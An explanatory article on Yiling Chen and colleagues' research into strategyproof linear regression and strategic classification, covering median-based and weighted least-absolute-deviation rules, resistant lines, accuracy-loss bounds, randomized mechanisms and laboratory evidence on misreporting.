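# Yiling Chen on learning from strategic agents: strategyproof regression and classification

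## Why would people misreport data to a learning algorithm, and what can they change?

Yiling Chen is a computer scientist at Harvard University who studies how to learn from people with a stake in what an algorithm learns. In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) looked for ways to fit a linear model that give nobody a reason to misreport. In *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, Chen, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked out how much accuracy such methods must give up. In *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020) studied people who manipulate their data to get past a classifier they have already seen.

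This kind of learning starts from a table of past cases. Each row lists a case's features, which the model uses to make its prediction, and its label, which is the value or class the model should predict. For a house, the features might be floor area and age, and the label might be the sale price. The task is regression if the label is a number and classification if it is a category, such as spam or not spam.

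Linear regression predicts a label by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding the results to a constant, the intercept. With one feature, this fits a straight line to the data points; with more, it fits a plane or hyperplane. A case's residual is its label minus its prediction. The usual method, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals. A linear classifier computes the same kind of sum and assigns one class if the result is zero or more and the other if it is negative.

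Data often comes from people or organisations that the result will affect, though textbooks mostly take the data as given. The papers call these people and organisations agents.

### Between noise and sabotage

Much of the research on bad data assumes either random errors, like those of a cheap thermometer, or an enemy who chooses the errors that hurt the algorithm most. Chen and colleagues place "strategic noise" between the two, where agents introduce errors on purpose but only for their own benefit. They consider the enemy model often too pessimistic. Self-interest also makes errors easier to prevent, because if the learner can find a rule under which each agent does best by being honest, the data should be clean. In *Incentive compatible regression learning*, Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) had already aimed to discourage people from adding noise rather than build algorithms that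 tolerate it.

Their example is a search company that pays people to score how well web pages answer a query, then trains its ranking on the scores. For the query "Jaguar", most search engines of the time put the car maker's site on top. Raters may misreport their scores even if they don't want a bad search engine. One who loves animals may give that site an unfairly low score, hoping to lift pages about the big cat, and a car enthusiast may retaliate by scoring car sites too high.

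### Three agents, a mean and a median

Suppose three agents hold the true values 2, 4 and 9. The data have no features, so the model is a single number used as the prediction for all three. Each agent wants that number to be close to its own value.

When three agents have true values of 2, 4 and 9, least squares returns the mean, 5, which leaves the agent at 9 with a residual of 4. If this agent reports 21 and the others report honestly, the mean becomes (2 + 4 + 21)/3 = 9 and the residual disappears. With n agents, changing one report moves the mean by 1/n of that change, so an agent has to exaggerate by n times its residual to eliminate it, here 3 × 4 = 12. This makes the prediction worse for the agents at 2 and 4, whose distances from it grow from 3 and 1 to 7 and 5.

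The agent at 9 stops at 21 because any higher report would push the prediction past its true value, whereas a saboteur would have reported a million. The agent at 2 can then report −19, which lowers the mean to 2 and gives another agent a reason to change its report. If the agents may report any number at all, they never reach a stable set of reports, because the mean cannot equal three different values at once.

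Now suppose the rule returns the median, the middle report, which is 4. If the agent at 9 reports 21 or 1,000, the median stays at 4. The agent can move the median only by reporting a number below 4, which lowers it to 3 for a report of 3, or to 2 for a report of 2 or less. Any such change makes the agent's own prediction worse. Similarly, the agent at 2 can only raise the median, which moves it further from 2. The agent at 4 already has a perfect prediction.

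A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns the agents' reports into a fitted model. It is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. For example, taking the median of the reports is strategyproof, but taking the mean is not. Under a strategyproof mechanism, agents don't have to guess whether others are honest, and the learner doesn't need payments or a way to check labels.

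Group strategyproofness is a stronger condition, under which no coalition can misreport so that some member gains and none loses. The median meets it too. If the number of agents is odd and their true median is M, a coalition can push the median above M only if some member whose true value is M or less reports a number above M. The prediction then moves away from that member's true value, so that member loses. The same argument applies to pushing the median below M. With an even number of agents, the rule must specify in advance whether it uses the lower or the upper of the two middle reports. Averaging them, as statisticians usually do, would let agents gain by misreporting, as they can with the mean.

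The mean minimises the sum of squared residuals, and the median minimises the sum of absolute residuals. Using the median to keep reports honest therefore gives a worse fit by the usual measure, with squared residuals that add up to 29 rather than the mean's 26. A rule that always returned 7 would also be strategyproof, but it would be useless because it ignores the reports.

Chen and colleagues assume single-peaked preferences, meaning that an agent likes an exact prediction best and, of two predictions on the same side of its true value, never prefers the more distant one. They assume nothing about how an agent compares a prediction that is too high with one that is too low, so an agent whose true value is 4 may mind a prediction of 3 more than a prediction of 8. Agents still can't gain by misreporting to the median, because if a misreport moves the median, it moves it further from the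 agent's true value on the same side. The assumption excludes agents who want a higher or lower prediction regardless of the truth.

### Evidence from shops and a laboratory

The usual example in this literature is the Spanish fashion chain Zara. Caro and Gallien, who worked with the company, described its old system for stocking shops in *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (2007). Each week a store manager received a list of available articles, which didn't show how many the warehouse held, and requested a quantity for every size. A warehouse team then adjusted the requests, usually downwards, to match the stock. Zara rewarded managers mainly for their own store's sales, and Caro and Gallien believed this often led managers to ask for more than they needed, particularly when they suspected that a popular article would run short. The new process combined managers' input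 with past sales to forecast demand, and Dekel and colleagues report that Zara uses regression for the forecast.

The case is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than later citations suggest. Dekel and colleagues quote a 2010 article in which Caro and co-workers say only that they "believe" this happened, and the quoted passage includes no count of inflated requests. Chen and colleagues cite the same article for "ample evidence", and Huang and colleagues state as a fact that managers frequently inflated their requests. The padding that Caro and Gallien described also happened under the old process, in which human staff trimmed the requests. A manager who expects the warehouse to cut a third off every order asks for 50% more. That fits single-peaked preferences if the manager wants exactly what the shop can sell, but fits poorly if the manager would always take more.

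Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012) ran a cleaner test in the laboratory, reported in *Strategic behavior in regressions*. They recruited 96 undergraduates in Valencia and put them in groups of eight that stayed together for 48 rounds. The experiment was framed as an income tax. In each round, a student had an income, which was an even number from 2 to 16, and a private "contribution" equal to that income plus a random error with mean zero and variance 4. Students could report any number from 0 to 24 as their contribution, and a computer used the reports to fit a line that predicted contributions from incomes. Each student earned 5 units minus the distance between the line's prediction for them and their true contribution, with a minimum of zero.

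Six groups played under least squares. The other six played under a resistant line, a strategyproof method built on medians. Both sets of groups faced the same series of random errors, so luck could not explain a difference between them. Perote and colleagues obtained these averages:

| | Least squares | Resistant line | With no misreporting or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 | 0 |
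| Slope of the fitted line | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Intercept of the fitted line | 1.45 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Earnings per round | 2.91 | 3.26 | 5 |

The gap in misreporting is large for so small a sample (p = 0.0039, comparing six group averages under each method), and it lasted. Under least squares the average misreport fell from about 3.5 to between 2.5 and 3, while under the resistant line it stayed at about 1.5. Under least squares the students with the highest income misreported most, by 4.23 on average against 1.92 at the lowest income, and the fitted line was too flat. Perote and colleagues expected students to earn more under least squares than under the resistant line if everyone was honest, but in the experiment they earned less. In the abstract of the journal version, Perote, Perote-Pena and Vorsatz (2015) add that subjects "never earn less" under the resistant line.

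The instructions for the least-squares groups included worked examples of profitable misreports, such as a student with income 16 and a true contribution of 10 who reports 2.3, which raises the payoff from 0.7 to 3.9. So the experiment is good evidence that people will use a profitable misreport once somebody has pointed it out, but it is less clear whether they would have found it unaided.

Misreporting under the strategyproof rule fell to 1.32, not to zero. Perote and colleagues had predicted that some would remain because many students would not realise that honesty was their best option. The median example suggests another reason, since the agent at 9 who reports 21 to a median neither gains nor loses. Strategyproofness ensures that agents cannot gain by lying, but many lies don't hurt them either. The remaining misreports in Valencia did little visible damage, as the resistant line's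 average slope and intercept were statistically indistinguishable from the true ones.

### Misreporting a label, altering a feature

Students in Valencia could lie about their contribution but not about their income. Similarly, in the two regression papers, features are public and fixed, and each agent can misreport only its own label, which it knows privately. The agents report their labels, and the mechanism then fits the model. Each agent wants the model to be accurate about itself, so it is reasonable to hope for a rule that elicits honest labels.

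In Chen, Liu and Podimata's paper on classifiers, by contrast, the learner first commits to a linear classifier, and an agent then changes its features but not its label. The running example is a spammer who studies the filter and rewrites an email, within limits, so that it reaches the inbox. The label stays the same because reworded spam is still spam, and the spammer has nothing to gain from sending a genuine message instead. The learner sees the altered email and its correct label, but never the original, and then faces the next agent. The paper's other example is college applicants who manipulate their test scores.

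A spammer, unlike a Valencia student, wants the model to be wrong. Agents in this setting "merely want to game it for their own benefit", and they gain nothing if the filter fails on other people's spam. Chen, Liu and Podimata therefore look for classifiers that make few mistakes after agents have reacted, rather than trying to elicit the original email. They measure success by Stackelberg regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed classifier, allowing for how agents would have reacted to that classifier.

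People can alter their features by gaming the algorithm or by actually improving. Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, contrasts an applicant who switches schools to get a better class ranking with one who improves by studying harder. The 2020 model leaves out real improvement and treats every alteration as gaming.

Work on misreported labels goes back to social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies voting. In 1980 Hervé Moulin characterised the strategyproof ways of choosing one number for people with single-peaked preferences. If the rule treats everyone alike, it must be a median of the reports and some fixed extra values. Javier Perote and Juan Perote-Peña extended the problem to fitting a line in a 2004 article. Its working-paper version, *Strategy-Proof Estimations for Simple Regression* (Perote Peña and Perote Peña, 2003), proposed a class of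 line-fitting methods as immune to manipulation by the people who generate the data. Dekel and colleagues then studied the question within a general theory of learning. They proved that minimising absolute error is group strategyproof when each agent cares about a single point, and that minimising squared error is not even strategyproof. Chen's 2018 paper builds on their work and on that of Perote and Perote-Peña.

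Research on altered features is more recent. Podimata credits Hardt and co-authors with introducing "strategic classification" in 2016, as a game played once in which the learner moves first. In 2018, Dong and co-authors extended it to repeated rounds and found conditions under which the learner's loss is convex, so standard step-by-step methods can minimise it. Chen, Liu and Podimata also studied repeated rounds, but did not require the loss to be convex.

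## Which regression rules make honest reporting the best choice?

When the model is a single number, choosing the median report gives agents no reason to misreport. Chen and colleagues looked for rules that do the same when the model is a line or a hyperplane. Their 2018 paper assumes that features are public, each agent can misreport only its own label, preferences are single-peaked, and there are no payments.

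The labels in this model can be any numbers, whereas statisticians usually assume that labels scatter randomly around a true line. A proof of strategyproofness therefore covers every possible data set.

In an example from Dekel and colleagues, owners of remote processors report their capacity, and a regression on the reports determines how much work each processor gets. More work brings in more revenue, but an overload is bad, so each owner wants a prediction close to their processor's true capacity.

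Suppose six agents have the (feature, label) pairs (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2), (5, 5), (6, 9) and (7, 6). The least-squares line predicts 6.48 for the agent at 6, whose true label is 9. Each unit that this agent adds to its reported label raises its prediction by 0.31, so it can get a prediction of 9 by reporting about 17.15. That misreport also raises the prediction for the agent at 7 from 7.55 to 10.65, further from its true label of 6.

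### Least absolute deviations

Least absolute deviations picks the line with the smallest sum of absolute residuals, which for these six agents is y = x. It predicts 6 for the agent at x = 6. If that agent reports 20 instead of 9, the line does not change.

Under least squares, a report pulls harder on the line the further away it is, so an agent can bring the line closer to its true label by exaggerating. Under least absolute deviations, a report above the line pulls upwards with the same force however far above it is. The agent at 6 already pulls upwards with full force when it reports honestly. It can change its pull only by reporting a label on or below the line, which can only lower its prediction, away from 9.

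Dekel and colleagues' proof also covers coalitions. Suppose some agents lie, the model changes from A to B, and no liar is worse off. For any liar whose prediction changed, B's prediction must then be on the same side of A's as the true label. Replacing each lie with B's prediction for that agent would not change the outcome, so assume the liars reported exactly that. Now move the model a small step from A towards B. For each liar, the step brings the prediction closer to the true label and to the lie by the same amount, so the total absolute error changes equally on the honest and the false data. Because A minimizes the total on the honest data, the step cannot reduce it there, and so cannot reduce it on the false data either. The total is convex, so B's total on the false data cannot be lower than A's. The two could still tie, but a fixed tie-breaking rule that prefers smaller coefficients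 rules out a switch between them, so A and B are the same model.

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper widens this result. The mechanism may give each agent's residual a weight w, and may add a regulariser h, which is a penalty on the model f that helps to prevent overfitting. It then minimises

w₁|y₁ − f(x₁)| + … + wₙ|yₙ − f(xₙ)| + h(f)

and is still group strategyproof, provided that h is convex. Dekel and colleagues' proof carries over because the weights affect the honest and false totals equally, and the penalty cancels. The weights can depend on the features but not on the reports, and Huang and colleagues add that they must not be negative.

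Machine-learning researchers already used least absolute deviations with convex penalties, and the theorem shows that these methods are group strategyproof too. When the model is a single number, a penalty of |f − 3| + |f − 10| acts like two extra agents who always report 3 and 10. With penalties of this kind, the family includes all of Moulin's rules that treat everyone alike. Without weights or a penalty, least absolute deviations gives only the median. Huang and colleagues later chose the weights to reduce squared error.

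Chen and colleagues appear to be mistaken in saying that quantile regression can also reward misreporting. Quantile regression multiplies the residuals of labels above the line by q and those below it by 1 − q, so q = 0.4 puts roughly 40% of the labels below the line. In their example of 20 data points, they report that an agent with feature 13.9 and label 7.4 gains by reporting 2,000. But the line that minimises the quantile loss on those points for q = 0.4 runs through (23, 6.6) and (71.2, 33.2), and it predicts about 1.6 for this agent. The agent's true label is already above the line, so reporting 2,000 leaves the line unchanged.

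Chen and colleagues left finding "a strategyproof version of quantiles" as an open question, but Theorem 1 covers quantile regression. An agent's quantile loss equals half its absolute residual plus (q − ½) times its residual. The second part splits into two terms. One depends only on the report, so it is the same for every model. The other is linear in the prediction, so it counts as a convex penalty. Quantile regression is therefore group strategyproof with a suitable tie-breaking rule.

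Other ways of measuring error can reward lying. Dekel and colleagues proved that if the penalty for a residual gets steeper without limit, as squared error does, then for some datasets an agent can gain by lying, unless the model can fit every possible set of labels. Penalties that get flatter as the residual grows can also reward lying. If the rule minimises the sum of the square roots of the distances, the best single number for the labels 1, 2, 4 and 6 is 2. The agent with label 6 can move the result to 4, which is closer to its true label, by reporting 4.

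### Resistant lines

Statisticians designed resistant lines to withstand outliers, and Perote and colleagues used one in their experiment in Valencia. The method puts agents with low feature values in a left group and those with high values in a right group, then finds the line that makes the median residual zero in both groups. Brown and Mood's version uses the two halves of the data, while Tukey's uses the outer thirds and ignores the middle.

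In the six-agent example, the left group is the agents at 1, 2 and 3, and the right group is those at 5, 6 and 7. The line y = x leaves residuals of 0, 1 and −1 on the left and 0, 3 and −1 on the right, so the median residual is zero in both groups. Least absolute deviations gives the same line here, but the two methods often differ.

If the agent at 6 reports 20, its residual grows from 3 to 14, but the median on the right is still zero and the line does not move. If it reports 4, the residuals on the right become 0, −2 and −1. Their median is −1, so the line has to move. The new line runs through (1, 1) and (7, 6) and lowers the agent's prediction from 6 to 5.17, which is further from 9.

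Chen and colleagues found that the rule can use ranks other than the median. It can make the k-th smallest residual zero in the left group and the k′-th smallest zero in the right group, for any k and k′ fixed in advance. With three agents in each group, this gives nine rules, each of which picks a different one of the nine lines that join a left agent to a right agent.

### From lines to hyperplanes

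A line has two coefficients and uses two groups, and more generally a model with m coefficients uses m groups. The rule requires a hyperplane that makes one chosen residual in each group zero. It isn't obvious that such a hyperplane exists, or that there is only one.

The ham sandwich theorem states that in m dimensions, one hyperplane can halve m sets at once. In three dimensions, for example, a single straight cut can halve two slices of bread and the ham between them, however they lie. If the label counts as a dimension alongside the features, the theorem gives a hyperplane that makes the median residual zero in each of the m groups. But there may be several such hyperplanes, and if the rule uses something other than the median, there may be none.

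In 2010 Steiger and Zhao proved that exactly one suitable hyperplane exists if the groups are "well separated" and meet a second, mild condition. Their groups could depend on the labels, though, so an agent might change the grouping by lying. Chen and colleagues therefore require the groups to be well separated by their features alone, and they drop the second condition.

Groups are well separated if, however they are divided into two sets, a hyperplane can separate the two sets. With two features there are three groups, and a straight line must be able to separate each group from the other two. This is possible when the three clusters sit at the corners of a triangle, but not when they lie in a row, because no line can separate the middle cluster from both outer ones. Equivalently, no single line passes through all three clusters.

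The proof depends on what Chen and colleagues call the hyperplane comparison lemma. For any two different models, one of them makes the higher prediction for every member of at least one group. If the models are lines, they cross at most once, and the crossing can't fall within both the left and the right group, so one line stays above the other throughout at least one group. With more features, the two models agree only along a hyperplane in feature space, if they agree anywhere. No hyperplane passes through all m well-separated groups, so at least one group lies entirely on one side of it.

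The lemma shows that the rule has at most one answer. If two hyperplanes both made the chosen residuals zero, one of them would predict more for every member of some group. All the residuals in that group would be smaller under that hyperplane, so the group's chosen residual could not be zero under both. Chen and colleagues prove by a counting argument that an answer always exists.

To prove group strategyproofness (Theorem 9), suppose a coalition lies and the model changes. By the lemma, the new model predicts more for every member of some group, or less for every member. Suppose it predicts more, and the rule makes the k-th smallest residual in that group zero. With honest reports, at least k members had labels at or below their predictions. If all of them had still reported honestly, their residuals under the new model would all be negative, and the k-th smallest could not be zero. So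 at least one of them lied. That agent's prediction was already at or above its true label and has now risen further, so the agent is worse off. The case where the model predicts less works the same way.

### An error in the earlier theorem

Perote and Perote-Pena (2003), in *Strategy-Proof Estimators for Simple Regression*, proposed a wider class of rules for fitting lines, called clockwise repeated medians. For each agent in a set S, the rule finds the median direction, measured clockwise, to the agents in a set S′. It then takes the median of those directions and draws the corresponding line. In the 2004 journal version, they claimed that these rules are strategyproof if S is contained in S′ or if the two sets share no members.

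Chen and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample for each condition. In the first counterexample, S contains (1, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 1.9), and S′ contains (0, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3). The rule returns the line y = 1 when everyone reports honestly. If the agent at (4, 3) reports 1.8 instead, the median direction from (5, 1.9) points to (4, 1.8), and the rule returns the line y = 0.1x + 1.4. This raises the agent's prediction from 1 to 1.8 and reduces its distance from the true label from 2 to 1.2.

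The two sets in this example share no members, but they alternate along the feature axis. Chen and colleagues showed that the result still holds, and strengthened it to group strategyproofness, in three cases: S and S′ are identical, a vertical line separates them, or they share no members and one of them has only one member. In all three, the rule is a resistant line in their generalised sense. The error does not affect the Valencia experiment, where the two sets were the three lowest-income students and the three highest-income students.

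### What every strategyproof rule has in common

All these rules limit an agent's influence in the same way. In the six-agent example, when the other five reports are fixed and only the agent at 6 changes its report, the resistant line predicts 6 for any report of 6 or more and 5.17 for any report of 5.17 or less. For a report in between, the prediction equals the report. The prediction is therefore the median of the report, 5.17 and 6.

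A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when every agent faces a choice like this (Theorem 14). The two bounds may depend on the features and on the other agents' reports, but not on the agent's own report, and either bound may be infinite. The agent can get any prediction from one bound to the other, and an honest report gets the one closest to its true label. The range can't have gaps. If agents with a true label of 6 could get 4 or 8 but nothing in between, some would prefer 4 and others 8. The mechanism couldn't satisfy both kinds because it receives only the reported label.

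The theorem makes it easy to recognise a strategyproof rule, but it does not show how to build one. All the agents' predictions must lie on one hyperplane, so the bounds must be compatible with each other, and Chen and colleagues could not find a general formula for them. Huang and colleagues still listed a complete characterisation as an open problem in 2026. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, added another family of strategyproof rules. They show that if strategic agents settle on a unique outcome under a regression rule, a mechanism that selects that outcome directly is strategyproof.

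When the model is a single number, every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof. Chen and colleagues used a two-agent example to show that this is not true when the model is a line. Their rule swaps the labels, so each agent's prediction is the label the other reported. Neither agent can affect its own prediction, so neither can gain by lying alone. But they can gain by lying together. If their true labels are 3 and 8, and the first reports 8 while the second reports 3, both get a perfect prediction.

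Similar rules exist for any number of agents. With one feature, changing an agent's report tilts the line around a pivot at that agent's position, so it can change everyone's prediction except the agent's own. Unless such a rule ignores the reports, one agent can sometimes help another by changing its report, without hurting itself. These rules have little practical use because they can't give an unbiased estimate of a true line even when everyone is honest.

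### Where the guarantees stop

The guarantees cover only lies about labels. Suppose the agent at (6, 9) could claim that its feature was 9 while reporting its label honestly. The resistant line would still be y = x, which predicts 9 for a feature of 9, so the prediction would match the agent's label exactly. Assuming that features are public is reasonable when the learner can check them, as with a shop's past sales, but not when the agents supply them.

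They also depend on agents wanting accurate predictions. The agent at 7 has a true label of 6 and a prediction of 7. If it instead wanted a higher prediction, like a store manager who would always take more stock, it could report 100 and raise its prediction to 10.6. The same report would give it about 53 under least squares, so the resistant line limits the effect of the false report but doesn't make honesty the best choice.

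Each agent must also control only one data point. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which two agents hold three labels each and the model is a single number. The first agent's labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0 and 1. The labels are evenly split, so the tie-breaking rule picks 0, and the first agent's average error is 2/3. If the first agent instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the model becomes 1 and its average error falls to 1/3. The one-point condition matters for the Zara example because a store manager requests many articles and sizes.

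Their remedy is to replace each agent's labels with the predictions of the model that fits that agent best, and then to fit one model to all the replaced labels. This is group strategyproof when the model is a single number or a line through the origin, but not for lines in general. For example, suppose one agent holds (0, 0) and (4, 1) and the other holds (1, 1) and (2, 0). The second agent can cut its average error from 5/8 to 1/2 by reporting its second label as 1. Chen and colleagues left rules for agents with several points to future work.

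Resistant hyperplanes require well-separated groups, which may be very small. With one feature, the two halves of the data work if no two agents share a value. With two or more features, Chen and colleagues did not know whether there are always groups that each contain at least a fixed share of the agents. There aren't always such groups if a yes-or-no feature is rare. Suppose homeowners report prices, the features are floor area and whether the house has a pool, and 1% of the houses have pools. All the houses without pools lie on a single line when plotted by their features. That line can't pass through all three well-separated groups, so one group must consist entirely of houses with pools and contain at most 1% of the data. Least absolute deviations avoids this problem because it needs no groups.

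## How much accuracy does honest reporting cost?

Least squares has the smallest possible squared error, but agents can gain by lying under it, so a strategyproof rule must sometimes fit the true labels less well. Chen and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy with an approximation ratio, which is the rule's squared error divided by that of least squares on the true labels, in the worst case over all possible labels. A ratio of 2 means the rule's squared error is never more than twice the minimum.

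Requiring a finite ratio rules out useless strategyproof rules, such as one that ignores the reports and always returns the line y = 0. If the true labels all lie on some other line, least squares has no error and this rule has some, so its ratio is infinite. A rule with a finite ratio must return a line that fits the true labels exactly whenever one exists.

### Between 2 and n

Chen and colleagues showed that least absolute deviations has a ratio of at most n, the number of agents, meaning that its sum of squared residuals is at most n times that of the least-squares line. For any line, the sum of squared residuals is at most the square of the sum of absolute residuals. Least absolute deviations minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, so its sum is no larger than the least-squares line's. The square of the least-squares line's sum is at most n times its sum of squared residuals.

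The rule can do this badly. Suppose the model is a line through the origin, nine agents have feature 1 and label 0, and a tenth agent has feature 9 and label 9. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a total absolute error of 9, so the tie-breaking rule picks the smallest, 0, and the squared error is 81. Least squares picks a slope of 0.9 and has a squared error of 8.1, a tenth as much.

Chen and colleagues also proved that, with four or more agents, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 for every set of features. In their proof, all agents but one have label 0 and features 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last agent has label Y. They choose its feature so that least squares has a squared error of Y²/2, while any line through the agent's point has at least Y². With three other agents, that feature is about 3.15.

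By Theorem 14, the last agent gets the prediction closest to its report between two bounds that it can't affect. This leaves two cases:

- If the rule fits the agent's label exactly for some positive Y, its squared error is at least Y², which is twice the minimum.
- If the rule never does so, the upper bound must be zero or less. For Y = 1 the agent's prediction is then at most 0, so its squared residual alone is at least 1, and the minimum is ½.

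This left a wide gap between 2 and n. Chen and colleagues asked whether any strategyproof rule was more accurate than least absolute deviations.

### Weighting agents by leverage

Huang and colleagues answered the question in 2026. They found a group strategyproof rule with a ratio of m + 1, where m is the number of fitted coefficients, including the intercept. They also proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio for every set of features. For a straight line, the ratio is 3, however many agents there are. For a model with ten coefficients and 1,000 agents, the guaranteed ratio improves from 1,000 to 11.

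Their rule is least absolute deviations with each residual weighted by the square root of the agent's leverage. An agent's leverage is how much its own least-squares prediction rises when it adds one to its report. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to m. They depend only on the features, so the rule is group strategyproof by Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper.

In the example with ten agents, the agent at feature 9 has a leverage of 0.9 and the other nine have about 0.011 each. Without weights, the nine agents' combined pull on the slope exactly balances that agent's. The weights make that agent's pull nine times as strong as theirs, so the rule returns a slope of 1, with a squared error of 9 rather than 81.

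The proof of the m + 1 guarantee is geometric. The n labels are the coordinates of one point in n-dimensional space, where the predictions that a linear model can make form a flat m-dimensional surface. The residuals form an arrow from the predictions to the labels, and the arrow's squared length is the squared error.

Least squares picks the point on the surface closest to the labels, so its arrow is perpendicular to the surface. Any other model's arrow has the same perpendicular part, plus a part along the surface. By Pythagoras' theorem, that model's squared error is the least-squares error, E, plus the squared length of the part along the surface. It remains to show that this squared length is at most mE for the weighted rule.

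Each agent's residual contributes an arrow along the surface whose length is the absolute residual times the square root of the agent's leverage. The combined arrow can't be longer than these lengths added together, and their sum is exactly what the rule minimises. The rule's sum is therefore no larger than the sum for least squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum for least squares is at most

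√(sum of leverages) × √(sum of squared residuals) = √m × √E.

So the part along the surface has squared length at most mE, and the total squared error is at most (m + 1)E.

### The worst case and an ordinary one

The six agents from the earlier example, at features 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, have leverages of 0.488, 0.310, 0.202, 0.202, 0.310 and 0.488. The weighted rule returns y = x, as the unweighted one does. That line's squared error is 12 and the minimum is 11.19, so the ratio is 1.07, well below the guaranteed maximum of 3.

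The proof allows for much more error than occurs here. The part of the arrow along the surface is 0.90 long, while the proof's upper limit is √(2 × 11.19), or 4.73. Most of the difference comes from adding the agents' contributions as if they all pointed the same way, when here they largely cancel.

A ratio of 3 requires a special arrangement. Suppose one agent at feature 0 and one at feature 2 have label 0, and four agents at feature 1 have label 1. Least squares returns y = ⅔, with a squared error of 4/3. The lines y = 0 and y = 1 tie for the smallest weighted sum, and the tie-breaking rule picks y = 0, which has a squared error of 4, three times as large. The line y = 1 has a smaller squared error for these labels, but Huang and colleagues' lower bound applies to this arrangement of features. Every strategyproof rule has a worst-case ratio of at least 3 for it, although the labels that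 produce that ratio may differ from rule to rule.

### Choosing the model by lottery

Huang and colleagues also asked whether randomness could reduce the loss of accuracy. A learner could choose at random among several strategyproof rules, with probabilities that don't depend on the reports. Honest reporting would then be best whichever rule was chosen, but the ratio would still be m + 1.

A weaker requirement is that honesty gives each agent the smallest loss on average, even if the agent regrets it after some draws. The answer then depends on how agents compare a small error with a large one. Huang and colleagues found these best possible guarantees:

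| When honesty is best | What agents mind | Best ratio | For a line | For ten coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the draw | Any single-peaked loss | m + 1 | 3 | 11 |
| On average | Absolute error | 2 − 1/(⌈m/2⌉ + 1) | 1.5 | 1.83 |
| On average | Squared error | m + 1 | 3 | 11 |

The symbols ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.

The simplest lottery, which Huang and colleagues credit to Feldman and Wilf, fits a single number. It returns the mean of the reports with probability ½, and otherwise a report picked at random. With the three agents whose true values are 2, 4 and 9, the agent at 9 can still cut its error under the mean from 4 to 0 by reporting 21. But the same lie raises its average error from 4 to 8 when the lottery returns a random report. The two effects cancel, so the agent gains nothing by lying.

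The lottery's average squared error is 39, which is 1.5 times the minimum of 26. The median has a lower squared error, 29, even though its worst-case ratio is 2.

Huang and colleagues designed *partial interpolation*, a rule that extends this lottery to models with more coefficients. It picks b agents at random, makes the model match their reports exactly, and uses the remaining freedom to minimise the squared error over all the reports. It is more likely to pick agents with high leverage and groups of agents whose features differ.

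An agent's chance of being picked is b/m times its leverage. If the lottery picks an agent that has lied, the model matches the lie, so the agent's error equals the size of the lie. If the lottery doesn't pick the agent, the lie can still pull the model towards the agent's true label. Averaged over all draws, this gain is at most (m − b)/m times the agent's leverage times the size of the lie. The expected harm to the agent is at least as large as the expected gain if b is at least m/2.

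Matching more reports exactly leaves less freedom to fit the rest, and the ratio, (m + 1)/(m − b + 1), rises with b. Huang and colleagues therefore use the smallest b that keeps agents honest, which is m/2. If m is odd, they choose between the two nearest whole numbers with equal probability. The resulting ratio is always below 2.

To fit a line, the lottery picks one agent, each with probability equal to half its leverage, and draws the best-fitting line through that agent's reported point. On every data set, its expected squared error is exactly 1.5 times the minimum. For the six agents, that is 16.8, compared with 12 for the weighted rule. A learner who expects ordinary data may therefore prefer the weighted rule, despite its weaker guarantee.

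The lottery also requires the learner to know which kind of error agents want to minimize. If the agent at 9 wants to minimize squared error, it can lower its average squared error from 20.3 to 18.3 by reporting 12 to the single-number lottery. The weighted rule works for all single-peaked preferences.

### Why squared error is the exception

When each agent's loss is its squared error, the losses add up to the total used in the ratio. Huang and colleagues' lower bound uses m + 1 agents whose predictions must add up to zero, while their labels add up to a positive number t. The residuals therefore add up to t under every model. Least squares gives each agent a residual of t/(m + 1), so the total squared error is t²/(m + 1).

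If any one agent lowered its report by t, some model would fit all the reports exactly, and a rule with a finite ratio would have to return that model. The conditions for honesty then determine how the agent's average loss changes as its report rises back to the truth. Huang and colleagues add up these losses and average them over a large range of labels. Even if the rule uses a lottery, the total approaches t², as if one agent had the whole residual, and that is m + 1 times the minimum.

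For every other power of the error, they found a lottery with a ratio below m + 1. It draws two models independently, each of which matches m reports exactly. Returning their midpoint halves the expected error in excess of least squares, but can tempt agents to lie. For powers of 1 or more, the lottery therefore sometimes returns a model beyond one of the two, which makes lying less worthwhile but also adds error. At the square, the added error exactly cancels the benefit of the midpoint. If agents care about the cube of the error, the ratio for a line is at most 2.83.

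### What GPT contributed

Huang and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.6-Sol and ChatGPT 6-Astra to explore proof sketches, check references and draft the paper. The researchers came up with the rule that settled the 2018 question, which weights absolute residuals by how strongly changes to the model can affect each agent's prediction. They write that GPT then derived the m + 1 guarantee on its accuracy and extended it to models whose coefficients must satisfy convex constraints.

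For the lotteries, the researchers proposed matching m reports exactly, and GPT suggested matching fewer, which brings the ratio below 2. The researchers constructed the m + 1 lower bound for rules without randomness, and at their request GPT extended it to lotteries in which agents care about squared error. The researchers take responsibility for the whole paper's correctness.

### If the learner keeps least squares

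A learner could instead keep a rule that rewards lying. In *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, Hossain and Shah studied the resulting Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own report. They proved that when reports are limited to a fixed range, least squares always has an equilibrium, and all its equilibria give the same fitted model. In equilibrium, each strategic agent either gets a perfect prediction or reports the highest or lowest number allowed.

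Suppose the agents with true values 2, 4 and 9 can report anything from 0 to 10, and the learner takes the mean of the reports. In equilibrium they report 0, 2 and 10, and the mean is 4. The median of their true values is also 4, so the learner gets the same result as it would from the median, which is a strategyproof rule, but from false reports.

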